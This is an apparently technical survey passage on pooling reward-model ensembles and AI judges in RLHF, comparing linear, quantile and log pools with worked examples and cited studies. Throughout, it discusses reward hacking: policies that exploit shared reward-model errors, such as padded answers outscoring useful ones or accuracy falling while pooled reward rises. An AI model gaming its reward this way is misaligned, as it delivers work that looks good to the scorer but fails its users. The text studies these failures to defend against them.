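In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. The researchers also simulated a *policy* (the model in training) choosing among three responses, the worst of which had a very noisy reward estimate. When the policy followed the estimates alone, it ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time. When it also took the variances into account, this fell to 0.15%.

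Some training algorithms make the problem worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores several responses to one prompt, then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful response scored 8, and a long one full of buzzwords scored 20. The group's mean was 9, so the useful response got −0.15 and the padded one got +1.66. Training would then make the useful response less likely.

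The usual remedy is to lower uncertain rewards. The size of the reduction depends on more than the mean, so the choice of pooling rule affects it.

### Deriving the effective reward

The training algorithm needs one number per response, the *effective reward*, in place of a distribution p. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by imagining an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution q but pays for the change:

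R = minimum over q of { E_q[r] + b × KL(q, p) }

Here E_q[r] is the mean reward under q. KL(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mean under q of ln(q/p). It is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. The constant b controls the level of caution. A smaller b penalizes the adversary less for moving q away from p, so the adversary can lower the mean reward further.

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[exp(−r/b)] and define

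q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/b) / C

This is p tilted towards low rewards. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any q,

E_q[r] + b × KL(q, p) = −b × ln C + b × KL(q, q*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when q equals q*. The effective reward is therefore

R = −b × ln E_p[exp(−r/b)]

Three common rules for ensembles of reward models follow from this formula. When b is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so R is close to the mean. As b approaches zero, R approaches the lowest reward possible under p, which for an ensemble of single scores is the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², R is exactly μ − σ²/(2b), the mean with a variance penalty that designers usually tune by hand. For other shapes the formula has further terms, starting with the third central moment divided by 6b², so a long lower tail reduces R further.

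Suppose ten heads each give a single score, and eight of them give 3 while two give −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56:

| b | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At b = 0.25, the variance formula gives a reward far below the lowest head's score, which can't be right for any distribution over those scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because a few heads give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. With five heads, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

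They set b equal to the coefficient that limits how far training may move the policy from its starting point, though they note that the two needn't be equal. Since b is in units of reward, it should suit the scale of the rewards. With b = 0.1, a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1 loses 5 units.

The caution is a choice too, because Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, b × ln E_p[exp(r/b)], from a Bayesian argument that involves no adversary. That version raises uncertain rewards, which would encourage reward hacking.

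### How the two pools change the ranking

In the running example, heads A and B score a response with normal distributions that have means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1. With b = 1, the effective reward is −0.5 under A alone and 3.5 under B alone.

The quantile average is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, so its effective reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For the linear pool, the expected value of exp(−r) is the average of the two heads' values, 1.649 and 0.030, which is 0.839. Its effective reward is therefore −ln 0.839, or about 0.175.

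Suppose both heads rate a second response as normal with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1. The two pools are then identical, and both give an effective reward of 0.7. Training a policy on the quantile average would favor the first response, on which the heads disagree, because its effective reward is 1.5, while training on the linear pool would favor the second, because the first gets only 0.175.

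| b | Disputed response, linear pool | Disputed response, quantile average | Agreed response, either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The two pools rank the responses differently until b reaches about 2.2. Above that, the higher mean of the disputed response wins under both.

The linear pool's effective reward is never the higher of the two. This follows from the earlier result on convex losses, because exp(−r/b) is convex in r. If Rᵢ is head i's own effective reward, the linear pool's is

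R_linear = −b × ln( w₁exp(−R₁/b) + … + wₙexp(−Rₙ/b) )

This formula implies that the linear pool's effective reward is at most Rᵢ + b × ln(1/wᵢ) for every head i. With A at −0.5 and a weight of one half, the limit is 0.19, however high B's mean rises. Under the quantile average, each extra unit in B's mean adds half a unit. When b is small, any head can therefore keep the linear pool's reward from rising much above its own. This is useful if A has detected a trick that raised B's score, and harmful if A is broken or uses a different zero point for some responses.

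The variance formula approximates the exact one poorly here. For the linear pool, with mean 2 and variance 5, it gives −0.5 at b = 1 and −3 at b = 0.5, while the exact values are 0.175 and −0.65. For a linear pool of normal heads, the exact formula requires no extra computation, because each head's expected value of exp(−r/b) has a closed form.

### Ensembles of copies

Most reward ensembles consist of heads that each output one number, which is equivalent to a distribution with all its probability on that number. Averaging the quantiles of several such heads gives a single value, their mean, which leaves no uncertainty to penalize. Taking the minimum or subtracting a variance therefore assumes a linear pool, and Hahami and colleagues do treat an ensemble as an equal mixture of its members' scores.

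This conflicts with the earlier advice to average quantiles when members are copies that differ by chance. That advice needs a correction for training, because the policy searches for responses whose averaged error is high. But the linear pool can overcorrect. Suppose ten copies each report a standard deviation of 1, and the sample variance of their means is 4. If their errors are independent, the error of their average has a variance of 4/10 = 0.4. The quantile average has a variance of 1, which leaves out that error. The linear pool has a variance of 4.6, so it adds 3.6, which is nine times the right amount. For n copies the factor is n − 1, so with two copies the linear pool adds the right amount. With many copies, a reasonable compromise is to average the quantiles, then increase the variance of the result by the sample variance of the means divided by n.

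Reward models trained from the same pretrained model are less independent than they look. For *Helping or Herding?*, researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overestimate the same responses.

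Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs gave better policies than ensembles of five from one run, and both beat single reward models. The researchers tried the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation and the minimum, and found that the minimum performed worse overall. Hahami and colleagues suggest this is because the minimum discards all but one score, which hurts when an ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

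A more recent comparison found little difference between rules. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five learned evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean for 10.8%, and the best single evaluator for 7.5%. No rule was distinguishable from the plain mean. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because a weak model wrote the answers and only about 37% of the problems had a correct one to pick. Choosing among finished answers also puts less pressure on the evaluators than training does.

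### Merging critics and averaging value heads

Researchers in robot control faced the same problem before RLHF became common. Their algorithms use *critics*, networks that estimate the total future reward of an action. A critic learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so an overestimate can spread through training. One remedy was to train two critics and use the lower estimate. In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) objected that this wastes the other estimate and offers no fine control over how cautious the estimate is.

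Truncated Quantile Critics uses five critics that each output 25 quantiles. It merges all 125 values into one list, drops the largest values (typically about 8%), and uses the rest as the training target. The merged list is a linear pool, and dropping the top values removes part of its upper tail.

The order of these operations matters. Suppose two critics each give 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a faulty third gives 11, 12, 13 and 14. Merging the lists and dropping the top three values, all from the faulty critic, leaves a mean of 3.4. Dropping the top value from each critic before merging leaves a mean of 5.3. Averaging the quantiles and dropping the top level also gives 5.3, because the faulty critic raises every level of the average. Kuznetsov and colleagues make this argument for truncating the mixture, though they call such a critic hypothetical. Their method beat earlier ones on every task in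 a standard set of simulated robots, by 25% on the hardest. For each task, they separately chose how many values to drop.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a recent method for language models, averages quantiles instead. It uses three *value heads*, which estimate at each token how much reward the finished response will earn. The heads share a *backbone*, the main network that turns text into features. Each head outputs 200 quantiles, and DVPO averages the three heads' values at each quantile level. Extra terms in the training loss shrink the lower tail to limit the effect of wrong negative rewards, and keep the upper tail wide to encourage exploration.

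Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science or mathematics questions. The rewards were unreliable because the "correct" answers came from a majority vote among the model's own attempts. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests:

| Method | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| PPO, a standard algorithm with one value estimate | 37.3% | 34.7% |
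| PPO with the minimum of several value heads | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Best other method tested | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| DVPO | 39.6% | 39.7% |

On dialogues, DVPO scored 86.8%, against 86.3% before training and 85.2% for PPO.

These results don't show that averaging quantiles is better than mixing, because none of the experiments replaced the quantile average with a linear pool. The method that took the minimum also lacked DVPO's distributions and extra loss terms, so it differs from DVPO in more than the pooling rule. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the basic quantile loss, DVPO's accuracy after training on science fell to 36.6%, below PPO's. About nine tenths of the difference between that version and full DVPO came from two small sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AMC23.

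The choice of pooling rule can also make little difference in this design. DVPO updates the policy with only the mean of the pooled quantiles, and a linear pool of the same heads would have the same mean. The rule could therefore affect training only through the targets that the heads learn from. One loss term penalizes differences between the heads, and the more alike the heads become, the closer the two pools are.

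### Heads for different attributes

The heads discussed so far all estimate the same quantity, but in other reward models each head scores a different attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) presents one such model, the Quantile Reward Model, which estimates 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes. A small *gating network* takes the prompt as input and gives each attribute m a weight g_m, and the weights sum to one.

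Dorka calls the final result a mixture distribution, but the formula is

Q_mix(u) = g₁Q₁(u) + … + g₁₉Q₁₉(u)

This averages values at each quantile level, so it is a quantile average rather than a mixture. The difference affects one of the model's stated purposes, showing conflicting preferences as separate peaks. If the harmlessness head has a single peak at a high reward and the helpfulness head has a single peak at a low one, a mixture would show both peaks, while the quantile average normally shows one in between. The quantile average can still preserve a conflict within an attribute, for example if people split into two camps over whether a response is harmful.

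When the heads score different attributes, a mixture would be the wrong choice anyway, because it would treat the gap between their means as uncertainty. A response can be very harmless and not very helpful without its overall reward, a weighted sum of the two, being uncertain. Suppose the running example describes helpfulness, with mean 0, and harmlessness, with mean 4. Even if both heads' distributions were very narrow, the linear pool would cut the effective reward at b = 1 from 2 to about 0.68.

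The mean of the sum is 2, but its spread depends on how the errors in the two attributes are related. Quantile averaging, as explained earlier, assumes perfect rank correlation. For jointly normal attributes with standard deviation 1 and equal weights:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | Effective reward, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (quantile average) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.88 |

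Perfect correlation is the most cautious assumption, because no other relationship between the same two distributions gives a lower effective reward. But it can distort comparisons between responses, because it penalizes too heavily those whose attributes are independent or negatively correlated. If people have rated the same responses on several attributes, developers can estimate the correlations from the heads' errors. If the model can produce joint samples, they can compute the weighted sum for each sample.

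A reward model may have several heads for each attribute, say three for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. One should first pool the three heads for each attribute, using either rule, and then add the two results. Pooling all six together would confuse disagreement about one attribute with a difference between the two attributes.

Dorka tested the model on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that gives a single value per attribute. This comparison uses only the mean, so it can't show which pooling rule is better.

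A second experiment did use the whole distribution. Dorka trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the expected value of −exp(−λr), where λ sets the aversion to low rewards. With λ = 1/b, this utility ranks responses in the same order as the effective reward, but its values differ, so training on it would differ too. The policy trained on this utility had higher 5% to 25% reward quantiles than the other policy and about the same mean. But the same reward model supplied both the quantiles and the training signal, so the quantiles can't show whether people would have seen fewer bad responses.

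### Errors that all the heads share

Reward heads that share a backbone take little extra compute because the backbone runs only once. But they also use the same features to score a response, so if the backbone can't distinguish a confident tone from a correct answer, every head may give a wrong answer a high and precise score. Both pools then give that answer a high effective reward with little penalty.

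*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen backbone, and the second trains a single linear head there, with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty. The third trains an ensemble of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify all layers of the network. The fourth switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the reward changes. The researchers trained versions of each on up to three datasets and tested them on RewardBench, using a score that rises with confident correct preferences and falls with confident wrong ones.

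No method was best in every setting. The backbone's size and earlier training mattered most. The two methods with a frozen backbone did well when the backbone came from a model already trained to predict rewards, but did worse than the other two when it came from a general language model. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The study didn't train policies against these rewards, so its results don't show which method best resists reward hacking. It also didn't compare pooling rules, since every method reduced its output to a mean and a standard deviation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

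Even separate networks share errors. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four evaluators reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. *Helping or Herding?* describes several faults that persisted in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluator models at first became more accurate at school mathematics, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the pooled reward kept rising.

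Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal such errors. Let q be a response's true quality and eᵢ head i's error, so that the head's score is q + eᵢ. If the true quality were instead q + h and every head's error were eᵢ − h, all the scores would be the same, and so would the disagreement between the heads. Both pools depend only on the heads' outputs, so each would give the same result in either case. A low between-member spread is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right, and any penalty based on that spread is best treated as a minimum.

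Finding a shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a program that verifies answers. A single stronger AI judge can mislead, because subtracting its score from every head's score adds the judge's own error to all the differences, where it looks like an error the heads share. Two outside checks with unrelated errors avoid this, because computing the heads' errors against each check separately and taking the covariance between the two sets leaves out the checks' own noise. When Afrin and Shihab tried to turn this method into a guarantee about the chosen response, 80 pairs of answers were far too few, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000. The checks should also use responses from the current policy, since a reward model that was accurate at the start of training may be wrong about the responses it has since encouraged.

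## Pooling the scores of several AI judges

Reward heads usually output numbers on a continuous scale, whereas an AI judge chooses among a few labels, such as the scores 1 to 5. Suppose two equally weighted judges score an answer, and judge A is certain it deserves a 1 while judge B is certain it deserves a 5. The linear pool gives each of those scores a 50% chance. The quantile average puts all the probability on 3, a score neither judge gave. The log pool is undefined because at least one judge gives each score zero probability. Adding a tiny constant to every probability avoids this. If the constant is one millionth, as in Liu and colleagues' work, the log pool gives 1 and 5 just under 50% each, almost the same as the linear pool.

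The better pooling method depends on why the judges disagree. A pooled score of 3 may be a fair summary if B rewards thoroughness and A penalizes long answers, but not if A detected a dangerous instruction that B missed.

### A rule for flagging low scores

Suppose a developer sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the pooled chance of a score of 2 or less is above 20%. Two equally weighted judges grade an answer as follows:

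| Score | Judge A | Judge B | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 35% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The quantile average gives 10% probability to a score of 2.5, 50% to 3, 20% to 4 and 20% to 4.5. Only the linear pool flags the answer. Even if the developer rounds 2.5 down to 2, the quantile average gives a low score a probability of only 10%.

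In a linear pool of four equally weighted judges, a judge that is certain of a low score adds 25% to the pooled probability of a low score, enough to trigger the flag by itself. With five judges, it adds only 20%, which is not enough. A developer who adds judges should lower the threshold if one judge should still be able to trigger the flag alone.

The quantile average can also flag an answer that the linear pool passes. Suppose judge A gives 30% to a score of 1 and 70% to 4, while judge B gives 30% to 3 and 70% to 4. The linear pool gives a 15% chance of a low score. The quantile average gives a 30% chance of a score of 2, because it averages A's 1 with B's 3.

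### Equal expected scores and equal rankings

In the example with the table, the judges' expected scores are 2.6 and 4.3:

| | Linear pool | Quantile average | Log pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.69 |
| Median | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Chance of 2 or less | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, so they give every answer the same expected score and rank the answers identically. Spearman's rank correlation with human scores, a common test of AI judges, depends only on the order of the answers and is therefore the same for both pools. A test of which of two answers has the higher expected score also gives the same result for both. This holds even if the weights vary from answer to answer, as long as both pools use the same weights for each answer.

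The two pools can differ in their flags, medians and stated uncertainty, and also in scores that penalize uncertainty. One such score, from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, subtracts the lower semi-deviation from the mean. The lower semi-deviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with values above the mean given a shortfall of zero. For the answer in the example, this cautious score is 2.64 under the linear pool and 3.01 under the quantile average. If both judges give a second answer a 90% chance of a 3 and a 5% chance each of a 2 and a 4, its cautious score is 2.78 under either pool. The linear pool therefore ranks the second answer above the first, while the quantile average reverses that order.

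No published study appears to have tested quantile averaging on the scores of AI judges. A useful test would compare the pools on something other than expected scores, such as how often human raters agree with each pool's flags.

### Using one judge's whole distribution

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested whether a single judge's distribution, before any pooling, contains useful information. It compared the judge's most likely label with the mean of its distribution, using four models from 2024 and two sets of human preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

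The gain varied. When judges graded single answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Ties explain most of the gain. Llama's top labels were equal for 35% of the pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties adds about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.5), or 6.7 percentage points. The cautious score was about half a point more accurate than the mean for each judge.

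In one experiment, the researchers pooled two distributions from the same judge. Llama compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because judges often favour an answer for its position. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when the researchers took the top label from each run and combined the labels, and 73.1% when they mixed the distributions before taking the top label. When they used means instead of top labels, accuracy was 73.2% whether they combined before or after taking the mean. The mixture is a linear pool. The study mentions the Wasserstein barycenter, which is the quantile average here, as an alternative for future work.

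The spread of a judge's distribution predicted human disagreement poorly. Across 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human ratings each, its rank correlation with the spread of the human ratings was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o and between −0.04 and 0.24 for Llama. On HelpSteer2, where people rate single responses from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's correlations were 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity.

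On HelpSteer2, the full distribution was still closer to the human ratings than a single score. For helpfulness, the average horizontal gap between GPT-4o's CDF and the human raters' was about 0.75 points with the full distribution and 0.87 with all the probability on the top label. On MT-Bench, using the full distribution barely helped.

Some features of a judge's distribution are unrelated to the quality of the answer being scored. On a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of 5 but only 0.2% to each number adjacent to a multiple of 5. A linear pool of such judges has many peaks, which reflect a preference for round numbers rather than different views of the answer. A pooled 20% chance of a low score therefore doesn't mean that 20% of people would give one, and developers should use answers that people have graded to set the threshold for flagging.

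### Learned weights and a log pool

Liu and colleagues pooled the score distributions of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models graded summaries, dialogue, explanations, helpful responses and translations, each on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, for ten settings in total. The pooling method, JudgeMoE, uses a small network, trained on human scores, that takes the six distributions for an answer and gives each judge a weight for that answer. The method then computes a weighted log pool, sharpens it slightly and takes its expected score.

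| Method | Mean rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Log pool, equal weights | 0.304 |
| Best single judge | 0.341 |
| Log pool, fixed weights that allow for correlated errors | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

JudgeMoE clearly beat equal weights, but its gain over the best single judge was unclear, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.088. This comparison was demanding because the researchers picked the best judge for each setting with hindsight. They later added six settings without changing the method. Across all 16, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and in 12 settings, a statistically significant result. However, some settings share data, so the evidence is weaker than 16 independent tests would provide.

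The best single judge in these comparisons was also a small model. Liu and colleagues tested larger models in four settings, where the mean correlation was 0.571 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.536 for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 0.497 for JudgeMoE. They estimate that running the six small judges takes about 1.4 times as much computation as running DeepSeek-V3.2. Someone with access to a much better judge may gain more by using it alone than by pooling weaker ones.

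A separate experiment compared log and linear pooling with two kinds of weighting network. One was an ordinary feed-forward network. The other, called DeepSets, applies the same small network to each judge, so the order of the judges doesn't matter. Training lasted longer than in the main experiment, so the figures aren't comparable with those above:

| Weighting network | Linear pool | Log pool |
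|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.362 | 0.375 |
| DeepSets | 0.383 | 0.407 |

The log pool did better with both networks, but switching to DeepSets helped more than switching to the log pool. Because the networks are trained only on errors in the expected score, a quantile average trained the same way would match the linear pool exactly, unless a later step sharpened the distribution before taking its mean.

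Much of the information was available without the judges' full distributions. The mean correlation was 0.263 with only their top labels, 0.310 with only their expected scores, and 0.367 with both.

### How one judge can veto a score

A judge can veto a score in the log pool without giving it zero probability. Suppose five judges each give 60% to a score of 4 and 20% to a score of 2, while a sixth gives 0.1% to 4 and 60% to 2. Each of the five favours 4 over 2 by a factor of 3, so together they favour it by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. The sixth favours 2 by a factor of 600, so the equally weighted log pool gives 2 a higher probability than 4.

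In the linear pool, the five judges each put 0.4 more probability on a score of 4 than on a score of 2, for a total difference of 2.0. The sixth puts about 0.6 more on a score of 2, and the largest difference any one judge could contribute is 1, so a score of 4 stays more probable than a score of 2. In the quantile average, a judge with a weight of one sixth can move each pooled quantile by at most a sixth of the scale's range, which is about 0.67 points on a scale of 1 to 5.

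This weakness probably contributed to JudgeMoE's worst result, on translations graded from 1 to 5. The best single judge had a correlation of 0.141 with human scores, while the equally weighted log pool of all six judges had a correlation of 0.002. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of −0.148, and removing it raised the pool's correlation to 0.039. JudgeMoE's learned weights gave that judge an average share of only 0.6%, but JudgeMoE's correlation was still only 0.038. Liu and colleagues then used separate validation data to choose the two best judges and retrained the weights, which raised the correlation to 0.165.

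Adding a good judge can also make a pool worse. On the scale of 1 to 10, COMET, a program built to evaluate translations, had a correlation of 0.433 by itself. When the researchers added it to a pool of three language models, JudgeMoE's correlation fell from 0.247 to 0.162. The equally weighted log pool's correlation rose from 0.203 to 0.393, which was still lower than COMET's alone.

### Scales that are only ordered

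An expected score treats the steps between scores as equal, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 1 to 2. Suppose a 5 is so much better than a 4 that it should count as 9. An answer that gets a 1 from one judge and a 5 from another then has an expected score of 5 instead of 3, while an answer that gets a 4 from both still has an expected score of 4. This reverses the ranking of the two answers under either pooling method.

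Changing the values, like taking logarithms, alters the quantile average but not the linear pool's probabilities. For the answer with scores of 1 and 5, the quantile average moves from the middle label to a point between the top two. The median pool avoids this problem when the number of judges is odd, because it takes the middle judge's label at each quantile level.

According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating ordered scores as equally spaced produces systematic reversals that more data can't fix. The article recommends a model with separate terms for the tested system's ability, the item's difficulty, the judge's severity and the thresholds between scores.

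*AGORA* (2026) pools judges through a similar model. It assumes that each item i has a hidden quality θᵢ, and that judge j gives it a score of at least k with probability

σ(αⱼθᵢ − βⱼₖ)

where σ is the logistic function, αⱼ measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and βⱼₖ is the judge's threshold for that score. Suppose an item has quality 0.5 and two judges both have α = 2. If their thresholds for a score of 4 are 0 and 2, the lenient judge gives at least a 4 with probability 73% and the strict one with probability 27%. Their scores often differ even though both respond to the same quality in the same way. A linear pool would treat that difference as uncertainty. *AGORA* instead estimates the quality, using five parameters per judge on a five-point scale.

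*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this kind of model to one judge with several versions of a prompt, to check whether the versions all measure the same quality.

Thresholds can differ a lot in practice. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with people on 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. Strong judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A flag for scores of 2 or less would catch many speeches that people found mediocre, even though the judge ranked the speeches well.

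The choice of scale also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was best in at least one of them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three ranges and found that AI judges agreed most closely with people on a scale of 0 to 5.

Renumbering a scale can change judges' scores even when the number of steps stays the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a scale of 1 to 7 with one of −3 to 3. For ratings of toxic language, the average score was off by more than 0.2 points in 20% of judge designs on the 1 to 7 scale and 73% on the −3 to 3 scale. For ratings of sentiment, the figures were 3% and 0%. Adding 4 to scores from the −3 to 3 scale therefore doesn't make them comparable with scores from the other, so it is safer to give every judge in a pool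 the same scale.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Like reward heads, AI judges often share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used earlier for correlated test cases, nine judges are then worth

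9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would reach.

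Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found a similar pattern in panels of 11 judges. On most items, nearly all the judges were right or nearly all were wrong, and larger panels made about as many errors as smaller ones.

Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench:

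| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet their errors were the most correlated. Adding weaker models produced the most independent panel but not the most accurate one, so independence is a poor reason to include a judge that is often wrong.

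Evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same model family make more similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, to check product data, and found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlation within families on one dataset but not on RewardBench. Giving the same models new prompts is a weak substitute for adding new models. When Liu and colleagues added four differently prompted copies to a pool of two judges, the average error correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.85 and JudgeMoE's results became slightly worse.

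Shared errors can also make both pools too narrow. The six judges in JudgeMoE had an average error correlation of 0.78. In the simple model of overconfident members described earlier, averaging six such judges reduces the squared error to 82% of a single judge's. The linear pool then has the right width if each judge's stated variance is about 63% of its squared error, and the quantile average has the right width if it is about 82%. Below 63%, both pools are too narrow, because judges with shared errors disagree too little to widen the linear pool enough. The true correlation may be somewhat lower than 0.78, since noise in the human scores looks like an error all the judges share.

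Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether ten judges preferred one side. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the draws when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. The standard error should therefore depend on the number of pairs rather than the number of votes.

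## Pooling the forecasts of AI systems

Researchers can test pooling rules directly on AI systems' forecasts, because they can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. Most of these tests use yes-or-no questions, for which quantile averaging doesn't work.

### Why quantile averaging fails on yes-or-no questions

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, averaging the quantiles of two equally weighted forecasts gives the impossible outcome "one half" a probability equal to the difference between the forecasts' probabilities of yes. Suppose one AI forecaster gives yes a 10% chance and another gives it 70%. The first forecast's quantile function is 0 up to level 0.9 and 1 above it, while the second's switches from 0 to 1 at level 0.3. Their average is 0 up to level 0.3, one half from there to 0.9, and 1 above that. This amounts to a 30% chance of no, a 60% chance of "one half" and a 10% chance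 of yes.

For forecasts of 10% and 70%, the linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 40%. The main alternatives here are the median and the average of the log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For a question with two outcomes, averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives the log pool, which is 34% for the same two forecasts.

The rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. If three forecasters give 0.1%, 20% and 30%, the average probability is 16.7%, the median is 20%, and averaging the log odds gives 4.5%.

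### Probabilities or log odds

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives several arguments for the linear pool. One is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Taking the median gives each outcome 25%, for a total of 75%. Rescaling makes the results add up to 100%, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C. Averaging probabilities gives each outcome one third without rescaling.

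Another argument for averaging probabilities is that it is exactly right if one forecaster has all the relevant information and nobody knows which one. It also limits the effect of a bad forecast, because one of ten equally weighted forecasters can't move the average by more than 10 percentage points. Averaging log odds has no such limit, because a single forecast of 0% can make the pooled probability 0%, as in any log pool.

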